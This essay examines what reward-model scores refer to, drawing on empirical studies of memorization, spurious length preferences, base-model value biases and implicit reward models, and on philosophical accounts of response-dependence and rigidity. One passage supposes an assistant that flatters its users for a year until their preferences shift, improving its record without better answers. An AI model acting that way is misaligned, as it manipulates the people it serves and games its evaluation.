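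*Preference Instability in Reward Models* traces the reversals to internal features that predicted the labels in training but respond strongly to these small changes. It isolates them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's internal state as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Suppressing the features most activated by these changes restores many of the correct rankings without retraining.

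### Which comparisons the model learns only as exceptions

Tests on pairs show which features move the score, but not how training produced the effect. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this by changing the training data. They used two datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and COMMUNITY with about 137,000. For each, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, so that every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5. Their measure of memorization is

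probability given to the evaluator's choice when the pair was in training − the same probability when it was not.

If a model gives the evaluator's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.4 when trained without it, the pair's memorization is the difference, 0.5. The model fits that label but would not have predicted it from the rest of the data.

Verhoeven and colleagues then had language models annotate every response for 84 features, including length, politeness, flattery and refusal, and added what the datasets recorded about the users and chatbots. They trained a small network to predict each pair's results from this information and estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

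In PRISM, the most informative feature was which of 21 chatbots had written each response. The reward models had learned the chatbots' styles and predicted that the generally more popular chatbot would win, and they tended to memorize the cases where it lost. On unseen pairs, they also predicted that longer responses and responses that did what the user asked would win, and they memorized cases where evaluators chose a short response or a refusal. In the PRISM pairs with the most memorization, the winning response was often very short, sometimes a single word.

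Suppose a careful evaluator chooses the correct answer "1869" over a paragraph with the wrong date. The reward model may fit that label as an exception and still score long wrong answers above short right ones on other questions. Adding a few such labels might therefore improve the fit to the training data without changing what the score depends on elsewhere.

In COMMUNITY, the models did much worse on unseen choices by users with at most a secondary education. Almost all these users came from a second recruitment wave, meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the result, and suspect the models memorized something specific to this group.

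They also found that the reward models memorized pairs with very different user ratings more than pairs with similar ratings. They call this a misallocation, because a model should be able to predict the easy cases from general rules and memorize only the hard ones.

These findings are associations, because nobody changed the length of a response while keeping the rest the same. The estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair. The main reward model was small, at one billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family gave strongly correlated results and the same conclusions.

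### Building the pairs into training

If a developer can make pairs that differ in one feature, they can also train on them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which merely accompany quality in the data. For the question-answering assistant, it would work roughly as follows:

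1. A language model lists the causal features for the task, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer so that one of them gets better or worse. For example, it changes 1869 to 1859 in a good paragraph. The developer labels the original as better.
3. The developer takes two answers about the canal and attaches them to an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg. Neither answer is any use now, so the label is a tie.
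4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The developer trains the final reward model on the original pairs and the new ones together.

A tie requires equal scores. If the model gave the longer canal answer more points for its length, it would do so under the egg question too, and the loss would push the two scores together. This works without anyone identifying length as a problem in advance. However, the ties would not prevent the model from learning to reward length only when an answer is on topic.

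Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also outperformed other methods when the reward model had to choose the best of many answers, where rare flaws are more likely to affect the result.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use pairs to decide how much each training example should count. Simple rules remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen answer, and the current model scores it again. If its lead over the rejected answer changes a lot, the example gets less weight:

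weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the rejected answer overtakes it. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1.2 points. If it still leads by 0.9 without its headings, s is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If it falls behind by 0.1, s is at least 1.3 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

With a four-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%, and overall accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1%. The weights have to be updated as the model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training.

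*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents a method that doesn't require rewritten answers. It splits the model's internal state into two parts and calculates the score from the first part alone. Training fits a second predictor to the evaluators' choices using only the other part, and adjusts the split so that this predictor fails. Information that helps predict those choices should therefore end up in the first part, called causal in the paper.

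### Where the line between causal and spurious comes from

Each of these methods depends on a division between features that should affect the score and features that should not.

| Method | What should affect the score | Source of the division |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | Features on a list, such as accuracy | A language model's view of what makes an answer good |
| DynaCF | Whatever remains after surface edits | The developers' editing rules |
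| Factored representations | Whatever predicts the labels | The evaluators' choices |

If evaluators often choose convincing wrong answers, convincingness predicts their labels, so the factored method will probably keep it. The method could discover a property nobody had listed, but that property would be close to approval. DynaCF would not remove convincingness either, because removing headings and stock phrases leaves most of what makes a paragraph convincing.

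Crome can separate accuracy from convincingness because the paragraph that gives 1859 gets the worse label even if it is as fluent as the original. But this works only because the developer, or the language model, has already decided that accuracy is what counts. The language model must also know the date. If it mistakenly "corrects" 1869 to 1859, the training pair teaches the reward model to prefer the error. The score might then follow what the language model believes rather than the facts.

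None of this is a defect if the developer knows which property they want and needs a score that follows it. But it limits what we can conclude when a reward model trained with Crome passes a test for accuracy. The result shows that developers can train a score to respond to a property they specified, but not that ordinary preference labels already contained that property.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy illustrates the risk of deciding by hand which features should not raise a score. They trained on rewritten pairs in which the version with more of a targeted feature was always labeled worse. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs on average. But people tended to like lists, so labeling the version with more lists as worse would teach the model to disagree with them.

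### What a failed test means on each account

Suppose that padding an answer with extra words raises its score by 1.5 points, correcting a wrong date in it raises the score by 0.5, and the evaluators don't care about padding. A developer who wanted the score to measure accuracy has a faulty reward model. Whether the score misrepresents accuracy or correctly represents some other property depends on which account of reference we use.

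If the property is defined by evaluators' responses, step 4 of the procedure determines whether the score is correct. The extra 1.5 points for padding are a mistake because the evaluators wouldn't prefer the padded answer, but they could be correct if the evaluators did prefer it. However, showing evaluators two answers that differ only in padding draws their attention to it, and an evaluator who objects to the padding there might have rewarded it in an ordinary comparison.

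Among the causal accounts, the test is most relevant to Fodor's, which concerns the frozen model. On Dretske's and Evans's accounts, what the score refers to depends on the training history, so the same failed test could mean either that the score refers to accuracy but is wrong, or that it refers to something else.

On Boyd's account, the developer's response to the failed test also matters. If they collect better labels or remove the effect of length, the test becomes part of the process by which accuracy regulates the scores.

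On functional accounts, the points for padding are a mistake if the score's function is to find accurate answers. If its function is to predict evaluators' choices, the points are a mistake only because these evaluators don't care about padding. On Neander's account, the points are probably correct, because the score has a mixed content that includes length.

These disagreements matter most when the intended property has almost no effect on the score. Fein and colleagues' DeBERTa model ranked concise correct solutions above wrong ones about half the time, which is no better than chance. If careful mathematicians had supplied its labels, the account adapted from Evans could still imply that its scores refer to correctness but indicate it very badly. Shea's account gives less support to that conclusion, because it requires a correlation between the score and correctness that helps explain some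 success of the system, and on these concise solutions there is neither a correlation nor a success to explain.

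## Keeping the preference data and changing the base model

A developer can also retrain the reward model on the same preference data from a different base model. Suppose evaluators compared two answers about the Suez Canal many times and chose "1869" 95% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels must score "1869" about ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 points higher, whichever base model it started from. If evaluators' responses alone determined the score, two reward models trained on the same labels should agree wherever the evaluators have a settled preference, even about answers nobody compared. If the two models rank such answers differently, something other than the evaluators' responses helped determine the scores.

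For a fair comparison, the developer should keep the loss and training settings the same and compare how the models rank answers to the same prompt, since each model's scores have their own zero point. Training from each base model more than once also helps, because two runs from the same base model can differ by chance. Disagreement between the models matters less where evaluators are split or indifferent, since the labels there don't give either model a clear preference to learn.

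### Scoring every token as a one-word answer

Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that reward models diverge more on unfamiliar data if their base models differ. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined what those differences are. They used ten public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma models and six on Meta's Llama models, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model processes. Gemma has about 256,000 of them and Llama 3 has about 128,000.

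One developer trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest at 3.36, with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25. The lowest scores differed more, going mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model.

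Across all ten models, those with the same base model tended to rank tokens more similarly. But models that placed close together on the RewardBench benchmark also ranked tokens similarly, and once Christian and colleagues controlled for this, the separate effect of the base model was small and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) strengthened the evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested the same ten models on 54 prompts, half of them requests for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording. They scored words from lists that psychologists had compiled for two kinds of value, rather than every token. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

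When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. These were moderate differences in emphasis, with effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. With bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, 3.67 against 2.33 on average. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

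The same difference appears before any reward model training. Christian and colleagues compared how probable Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B made these words as answers, and found the same pattern both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original pretrained versions. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If Llama were a version of Gemma that someone had trained to get high scores, the score it was trained on would be, up to a constant for each prompt, proportional to

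log [P_Llama(y | x) / P_Gemma(y | x)].

This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities for the token. With this weighting, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt, and "Love" ranked second to last, above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

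### Training Llama, Gemma and Qwen on the same comparisons

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about constant. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, while scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model.

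They then trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more pairs reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 or more to mitigate it. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favored communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between the Qwen-based model and the other two remained after training on the largest sample.

A separately trained pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models kept a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. These models come from the same developer as the models that favored "freedom" and "love", so they are not independent evidence. Their training objective also included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too. Christian and colleagues say more targeted experiments would be needed to tell.

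The main limitation of this work is its use of one-word answers. They make an exhaustive search possible, but people seldom ask an assistant for the greatest thing ever in one word, and the training data presumably contained few such comparisons. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but they did not formally test their main hypotheses on those answers. The controlled runs used only models of two to three billion parameters. The difference also appeared in public reward models of up to 27 billion parameters and in language models of up to 70 billion, but nobody has shown how much preference data a large reward model would need to overcome the difference.

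Evaluators also probably have no settled preference between love and freedom. If they don't, these results show that the base model influences the score where the labels don't determine it. The labels could still determine the score everywhere else.

### What "alignment resistance" measures

A reward model can also disagree with its own training labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment resistance as the share of preference pairs in which the trained model still gives the rejected answer the higher score. Alignment resistance was 26% for a 435-million-parameter reward model built on DeBERTa, measured on 160,800 pairs published by Anthropic. The abstract links this figure to pairs where an AI labeler disagreed with people, but the calculation covers all pairs in the dataset.

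An earlier version of the model, trained only on other data, ranked the answers differently from people on 43% of the pairs, so training helped. But on 8% of all pairs, the earlier version matched people's ranking and the later one did not.

A model that fits the labels as well as possible could show the same 26%, so the figure doesn't establish that something in the model resists the labels, as the name suggests. If evaluators choose the better of two similar answers 74% of the time, even the best possible score will disagree with the other 26% of their choices. Many of the pairs were hard to tell apart, and GPT-4 Turbo, the AI labeler, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them. When it did find a difference, it agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as people did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked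 the opposite way.

Revel and colleagues suggest that the two AI systems may share an understanding of helpfulness that sometimes differs from the evaluators', and that this may come from pretraining. They couldn't test this without the pretraining data, and they used only one base model. Training other base models on the same 160,800 pairs would help test the explanation. If only one of the resulting models got a pair wrong, that would suggest that its base model was the cause, whereas pairs that all of them got wrong would more likely have noisy labels, although base models pretrained on similar text might also share a bias.

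### The same base model with two ways of computing the score

Even the same labels and the same base model can produce reward models that disagree. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, changed only how the score is computed. An explicit reward model has the usual linear layer. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that the language model gives to answers:

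r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. If training makes an answer e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, its score is β.

In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and always labeled the agreeing answers as better. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, almost always scoring the disagreeing answer higher.

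Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the score of an answer that isn't in the training data. They assume for simplicity that the internal states stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is then proportional to

h · (h₊ − h₋),

where h, h₊ and h₋ are the internal states for the new answer, the chosen one and the rejected one. Suppose that these states are just two numbers, with (1, 0) for "I agree" and (0, 1) for "I disagree". If "That's right" has the state (0.9, 0.2), the product is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so its score rises along with that of "I agree". The labels never mentioned "That's right". Its score rises because the base model already represents the two answers similarly.

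An implicit model's score also depends on individual words. Training makes the words of the chosen answer more probable, and because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, likely alternatives can become less probable. Training may therefore lower the score of a paraphrase that uses those alternatives, even though it means the same thing. For the same reason, training may raise the score of a paraphrase of the rejected answer.

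Implicit models can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both probably doesn't explain why they do worse than explicit models. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but never produced one.

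The difference also appeared in larger experiments with six base models of one to eight billion parameters. After training on general chat data, explicit models usually did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Developers therefore can't assume that the explicit design is always more accurate.

### One property or two

Two reward models trained on the same labels may rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. Their scores might refer to the same property, in which case at least one is wrong, or to different properties, with each score right about its own. The accounts of reference lead to different conclusions when we extend them to this case.

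Accounts that fix reference by facts about the evaluators or the developers favor a single property as the referent of both models' scores, because those facts are the same for both models. If evaluators' responses define the property, the model that ranks the answers as they would is right and the other is wrong. If the definition requires every evaluator to agree and they are split, as they may be over "love" and "freedom", neither answer is better, so both models would be wrong to rank one above the other. On the account adapted from Evans, the scores have the same referent because the dominant source of the labels is the same for both models. Functional accounts give the same result if the score's function is to predict these evaluators' choices, or if developers use both models for the same task. Boyd's account does too if staff check and retrain both models in the same way.

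If what a score refers to depends on the trained model itself, two reward models trained on the same preference data but from different base models could have scores that refer to different properties. On Neander's account, a score's content depends on the features that training made the model respond to, and these can differ with the base model. Fodor's test could also give different results for the two models once they are frozen. The scores could also refer to different properties if a network's inductive bias helped to fix reference.

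The paraphrase experiment makes the second reading less attractive. If the implicit model is right about its own property, that property can't be agreement with the statement, since the model scores paraphrased disagreement higher than paraphrased agreement. It can't be the use of the trained wordings either, since two paraphrases without those wordings would then tie. It would have to be something like "agrees in one of the original wordings, or disagrees in other words", which is about as contrived as quus. It seems better to say that the implicit model is wrong about the paraphrases. A defender of Neander could still describe the content in terms of the particular words that raise the score, but not as agreement.

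Two reward models may also disagree because their base models contain different information. If one base model learned from its pretraining text that the canal opened in 1869, and the other learned 1859, their reward models could rank the answers differently even though both scores refer to accuracy. The developer could test this by adding a page from a reliable history of the canal to the prompt. If both models then preferred "1869", the disagreement probably came from different information about the date. If one still preferred the long paragraph with the wrong date, it probably gives more weight to length or some other feature. The developer couldn't run this test on "love" and "freedom", because no page could establish which is correct.

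Another test is to show the disputed pairs to the original evaluators. Christian and colleagues (2025) made a looser comparison, using about 1.8 million choices between things and concepts by 12,515 users of a website. From their correlations, we can estimate that two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, but that a reward model agreed with the users' ranking only about 65% of the time. The users were not the people who had labeled the training data, and they saw pictures. On a dispositional account, a clear preference among the original evaluators would show which model was wrong, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that the two scores refer to different properties.

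More labels could provide evidence about that disagreement if the developer tested the models on a different topic. If adding labels on history questions also narrowed the gap between the models on medical questions, the evaluators' choices would be bringing both scores closer to the same property, as Boyd's account requires. If the gap closed only on the newly labeled pairs, the models might have learned those pairs as exceptions while still following different features elsewhere. The Llama and Gemma results resemble the first outcome, because ordinary preference data narrowed a gap in one-word answers. The Qwen results look more like the second, though training on more pairs might still have closed the gap.

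## Asking how the answer depends on the evaluators and contexts that exist

A developer can also keep the base model and change the evaluators. Suppose a student tells the question-answering assistant that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and asks for help with an essay. A blunt answer begins by correcting the date to 1869. A deferential answer praises the essay plan at length and gives the correct date near the end. Both answers are accurate. Evaluators in group P choose the blunt answer in 70% of comparisons, while evaluators in group Q choose it in 30%.

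A reward model that fits P's labels scores the blunt answer ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher, and one that fits Q's labels scores it 0.85 points lower. Suppose the developer says the score refers to what evaluators would approve, meaning the answer most of them would choose. We then have to ask which evaluators the developer means.

### Rigid and non-rigid readings

Suppose Maria won a race and Tom came second. Someone who says "If Tom had run faster, the winner would have been Tom" uses "the winner" for whoever wins the imagined race. Someone who says "If Tom had run faster, the winner would have gone home disappointed" means Maria, who won the actual race.

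"What evaluators would approve" has the same two readings. On a rigid reading, it concerns the responses of the actual evaluators (here, the P evaluators who labeled the data), even when we imagine others in their place. On a non-rigid reading, it concerns the responses of whichever people are in the case we are discussing. In the table, these are the people the assistant serves.

| Case | Answer with the higher score | Rigid reading | Non-rigid reading |
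|---|---|---|---|
| P labeled the data, and the assistant serves P | Blunt | Blunt is better, so the score is right | Blunt is better, so the score is right |
| P labeled the data, and the assistant serves Q | Blunt | Blunt is better, so the score is right | Deferential is better, so the score is wrong |
| Q had labeled the data from the start, and the assistant serves Q | Deferential | Blunt is better, so the score is wrong | Deferential is better, so the score is right |

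In the second case, someone who accepts the rigid reading can agree that 70% of Q would prefer the deferential answer. They deny only that the score refers to Q's preferences.

The rigid verdict in the third case judges the imagined developer's score by the property our own phrase picks out. It looks odd because that developer collected labels from the very people the assistant serves and fitted them perfectly. *Red, Bitter, Best*, Yablo's review of a book by Frank Jackson, explains a distinction of Jackson's that helps here. We can ask whether a sentence, as we actually use it, is true of some other possible situation, or we can suppose that the situation is the actual one and ask whether the sentence is then true.

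For example, suppose the developer doesn't yet know whether the hiring agency recruited P or Q. If it turns out that Q labeled the data, Q are the actual evaluators, and the deferential answer is better even on the rigid reading. If P labeled the data, the blunt answer is better on that reading, even when we imagine that Q had labeled it instead. The rigid reading therefore makes the property depend on who actually labeled the data, but not on who labels it in cases we imagine.

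The non-rigid reading also requires choosing whether the property depends on the people who labeled the model's training data or the people the model serves. If it depends on the labelers, the score in the second case is right after all. A developer who speaks of "evaluators" may not have noticed the difference, because people often assume that labelers and users are alike.

### Red, bitter and good

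Railton (1998), in *Red, Bitter, Good*, asks how far value resembles color. Many philosophers have wanted to explain value away because they think that calling a thing good only expresses a response to it. Railton points out that human sensibility plays a part in color too, yet we still say that objects are colored and that their colors guide our judgments. It would take a further argument to show that talk of color misrepresents the world, and he considers whether the same is true of value.

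"Red" seems to fit the rigid reading and "bitter" the non-rigid one, though both color and taste involve our responses. Yablo observes that a red thing can't stop being red just because people's experience of it changes. If a virus made ripe tomatoes look gray to everyone, we would say that red tomatoes now looked gray. For bitterness, Yablo uses the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that the chemical phenol-thio-urea would stop being bitter if it no longer tasted bitter to people.

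Yablo uses the contrast to raise a puzzle for Jackson, who starts from the platitude that yellowness is the property objects seem to have when they look yellow, and concludes that colors are physical properties of objects. A parallel platitude holds that bitterness is the property things seem to have when they taste bitter, yet bitterness seems to depend on the people tasting. Two properties can thus have definitions of the same form and still differ in rigidity, so we can't tell from the definition "what evaluators would approve" which reading to adopt.

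We can compare several properties of answers with red and bitter. Being pleasant to read seems to be like being bitter. If readers came to find long sentences tiring, answers full of them would no longer be pleasant, even if an earlier generation had enjoyed them. Accuracy doesn't depend on readers' responses in either way, since no change in readers could make 1859 the right date. Helpfulness is harder to place. An answer helps only if the reader can use it, which varies between people, but a wrong date doesn't help a student who likes it.

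Philosophers also disagree about value in general. López de Sa (2006) defends the intuitions behind a non-rigid reading and urges philosophers who don't share them to reconsider. He argues that realism about value, even in a dispositional form, can't account for internalism, roughly the idea that a value must be suitably connected to the concerns of the people for whom it is a value. This seems a good reason to prefer the non-rigid reading for style and tone, but a weaker one for helpfulness, since people can be mistaken about what helps them.

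### Whether rigidity makes the property objective

Vallentyne explains why many philosophers prefer rigid accounts of morality. Suppose a change in the atmosphere led people to approve of torture for fun. On a non-rigid account that takes people's responses as they are, torture for fun would then be permissible among those people, which Vallentyne calls the problem of depraved reactions. Counting only the responses people would have if they were informed, rational and benevolent reduces the problem. A rigid account avoids it more simply, because only our actual responses count, and we disapprove of torture.

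However, Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts are no longer response-dependent in any interesting sense. We can follow his reasoning with the P evaluators:

1. Their choices respond to features of the answers, such as putting the correction first.
2. We combine all the features that are enough to win their approval into one. It may be disjunctive, such as "puts the correction first or names a source".
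3. Because we hold P's dispositions fixed, an answer in any imagined situation has the rigid property exactly when it has this combined feature.
4. If two properties necessarily belong to the same things, they are the same property. The rigid property is therefore the combined feature itself.

On this view, P's approval only identifies the feature. Vallentyne compares this with an account on which we identify water as the clear stuff in our rivers. That stuff is H₂O, and H₂O would still be water in a place where the rivers contained something else. Likewise, an answer that put the correction first would have P's property even if nobody, including P, liked it anymore.

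One assumption Vallentyne states is that some features are enough, given the laws of nature, to produce the response. This is doubtful when 70% of evaluators choose the blunt answer, because bluntness doesn't guarantee any one evaluator's choice. We could repair this by defining the response as the majority's choice. He also assumes that any disjunction of features is itself a feature, and grants that someone with a stricter notion of a natural property could deny this. If P like blunt answers about history, gentle ones about illness and jokes about football, the rigid property would be a list of items with little in common.

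Rigidity therefore makes the property objective in one way, because once P's dispositions are fixed, no one's later opinion affects which answers have the property. But which property we have picked out still depends on whose dispositions we started with. Vallentyne adds in a note that a rigid account tied to the speaker's own society makes moral words work like "I" and "now". Two people who say "I am hungry" use the same words about different people. Similarly, a developer who hired P and one who hired Q could both use "what evaluators would approve" rigidly and refer to different features. Vallentyne also mentions, but doesn't explore, giving special status to one original use, as when a baptism fixes a name. For a reward model, the original use might be the first set of labels.

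David Lewis considered the rigid reading for values and wasn't satisfied with it. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes his example of people who are disposed, under ideal conditions, to value seasickness and petty sleaze above all else. On the rigid reading, these things would still not be values, because we don't actually value them. But Lewis thought that rigidifying served more "to hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it, since values still depend on something that could easily have been different.

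### Privileging the people who happened to be asked

A critic can make this worry more specific by supposing that the developer hired P because an agency had an office in their city. On the rigid reading, the score correctly ranks the blunt answer higher even for Q, although most of Q dislike it. The critic objects that P's taste has become the standard for everyone because of how the developer happened to recruit.

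We can't escape the charge by replacing P with evaluators who don't exist. Vallentyne points out that any property counts as response-dependent if we may invent the people who respond. Squareness, for instance, would be whatever perfect detectors of squareness perceive as square. We could similarly define accuracy by the choices of perfect detectors of accuracy, but we would learn nothing about accuracy. He therefore suggests restricting the definition to beings who exist. These include P and Q, who disagree.

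Koons doubts that more information and time would lead P and Q to agree in the moral case. He thinks the idea that they would relies on what he calls the myth of the innocent disposition. An innocent disposition would be one that a person's upbringing and earlier commitments haven't shaped. Two people with full information may still differ about eating animals because one of them was already committed to animal rights. We can't require that everyone start with the correct commitments, since we were relying on the account to determine what is correct.

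Evaluators aren't innocent in this sense either. P may like blunt answers because a previous employer's guidelines praised directness. If so, giving P an hour per comparison would only let them apply those guidelines more carefully. But Koons is arguing against accounts based on feelings and desires. He finds accounts based on judgments less worrying because reasons bear on judgments more directly. A developer who asks "Which answer will leave the student with the right date?" can test the replies by asking students for the date later, while replies to "Which answer do you prefer?" are much harder to test.

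The best reply to the charge is that we need a fixed standard to criticize changes in the evaluators. Suppose the assistant flatters the people in P for a year, and the share who choose the blunt answer falls from 70% to 30%, so that they now respond as Q do. On the non-rigid reading, the deferential answer has become the better one, and the assistant has improved its record without changing its answers. On the rigid reading, P's original responses still set the standard, so the blunt answer is still better and the assistant has made its users worse judges by that standard. This is a mild version of the problem of depraved reactions, with the flattering assistant replacing the atmosphere.

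A defender may add that a developer can use P to pick out a property without endorsing it, just as people who picked out water by their own rivers didn't claim that their rivers were better than others. The developer can hold that the score refers to what P approve of and still conclude that it is the wrong score for an assistant that serves Q.

I think this reply shows that a rigid standard is useful, but not that P should supply it. A standard fixed by Q's original responses would expose changes in Q equally well. The developer needs a separate reason to prefer P, such as that P checked the facts or that the assistant is meant for people like P. The developer also doesn't have to use only one reading. Vallentyne thinks we can legitimately judge actions both from the agent's own perspective and from a more objective one, and that we do both. Similarly, a developer could ask whether an answer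 suits the people who receive it, and then whether it meets a standard that the assistant can't shift by influencing them.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem for causal accounts by adapting Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", is XYZ instead of H₂O. Most philosophers judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. So if a visitor from Twin Earth pointed to a glass of H₂O and denied that it was "water", they wouldn't be contradicting us.

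On Moral Twin Earth, people use words such as "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. Suppose that a property to do with the consequences of actions regulates our use of "right", while a property to do with duties regulates theirs. On Boyd's causal account, a term refers to whatever property regulates its use, so the two words refer to different properties. If an Earthling calls it right to break a promise to save more people and a Twin Earthling calls it wrong, the account implies that they aren't disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons expect us to judge that the two speakers do disagree, and if that judgment is correct, the account is wrong about what "right" refers to.

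Koons notes that philosophers have also made arguments of this kind against response-dependent accounts. Such accounts may also give "right" two meanings if they tie the word to the different responses of two communities.

Some respond by questioning the intuition. Whether a word in another community's language refers to the same property as ours is a question about translation, and knowing our own language may not make us reliable judges of it. The story also includes very little detail about the other community. If careful argument would eventually lead its people to give up their emphasis on duties, the same property might regulate both words over time, even if current use differs. Boyd also requires that using a term give people knowledge of the property, so two words can refer to the same property even if their uses have different causes.

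Other replies accept that there is a conflict but explain it without a shared meaning. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling may disagree about what to do. If they had to decide together whether to break a promise, one would be for it and the other against it, whatever their words referred to. They may also disagree about how to use a word when something depends on its use. For example, two council members might agree on every fact about chess but argue about whether it is a sport, because sports clubs get free use of the town hall.

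Yablo thinks we conclude that someone means something different by an evaluative word only as a very last resort, because we use evaluative language together to work out how to act. If people could leave an argument by claiming a private meaning, they could avoid justifying what they do. Horgan and Timmons could say that this practice keeps the reference of "right" the same across communities. A defender of the causal account could say that it explains why we assume a common reference on Moral Twin Earth even though there isn't one.

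The thought experiment is less informative about scores than about words. When two reward models rank the blunt and deferential answers differently, they don't exchange reasons or revise their rankings in response, so we have little reason to insist that their scores share a referent just so that the difference counts as a disagreement. The people who describe those scores as measures of helpfulness can give each other reasons and change their minds.

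### Whether two developers disagree about "helpful"

Suppose one developer hired P and says the blunt answer is more helpful, while another hired Q and says the deferential answer is. If each means only that most of their own evaluators would choose that answer, both are right, and they don't disagree because their claims are about different evaluators.

The two developers can find out whether they mean only this by telling each other who their evaluators were. If that ends the argument, each was reporting what their own evaluators preferred. But the first developer might reply that Q don't realize how many students never reach the correction and so copy a wrong date. The second might reply that P don't realize how many students stop reading after being corrected. Both developers are then treating their evaluators' choices as evidence about something else, such as whether the student ends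 up with a good essay, and at least one of them may be wrong about it.

Jackson's theory would let us quickly conclude that two groups mean different things by the same word. He holds that "right" refers to the property that plays a certain role in mature folk morality, the view that ordinary moral thinking would reach after debate and critical reflection. If different groups reached different mature moralities, he says, they would mean different things by their moral words. If the same holds for "helpful", the developers mean the same thing by it only if their views would eventually converge.

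Yablo objects that people don't stake their ability to communicate on such a risky prediction. Jackson himself thinks ordinary speakers are too sensible to assume that all red things share a distinctive physical feature. It would be surprising if the same speakers assumed that all moral disputes would end in agreement. They may argue because they hope to agree, without expecting to. Yablo also doubts that we can describe the mature view without using evaluative words. If tomorrow's moralists gave in to self-interest, we wouldn't defer to them, so we must mean the view that people would reach by reasonable steps. But then we need to know what "reasonable" refers to, and defining it by a mature theory of reasonableness is circular.

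On Yablo's view, if we treat a dispute as a real disagreement, neither side can claim that the meaning of the word settles the matter in its favor. He thinks our use of "reasonable" allows a critic to convince us that what we have always done was unreasonable. If a developer defines "helpful" as "what P would choose", no critic can be right that P chose the less helpful answer. The developer can still say that the critic's answer would suit students better, but needs a word other than "helpful" to describe how it is better.

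I would therefore treat the developers as disagreeing whenever they are deciding what an assistant should do for the same users. Their scores may still refer to different things. On a dispositional account, one score would refer to P's approval and the other to Q's. On a functional account, both scores could refer to helpfulness if both developers use them to find helpful answers. In that case, at least one score ranks this pair wrongly, unless the answers are equally helpful.

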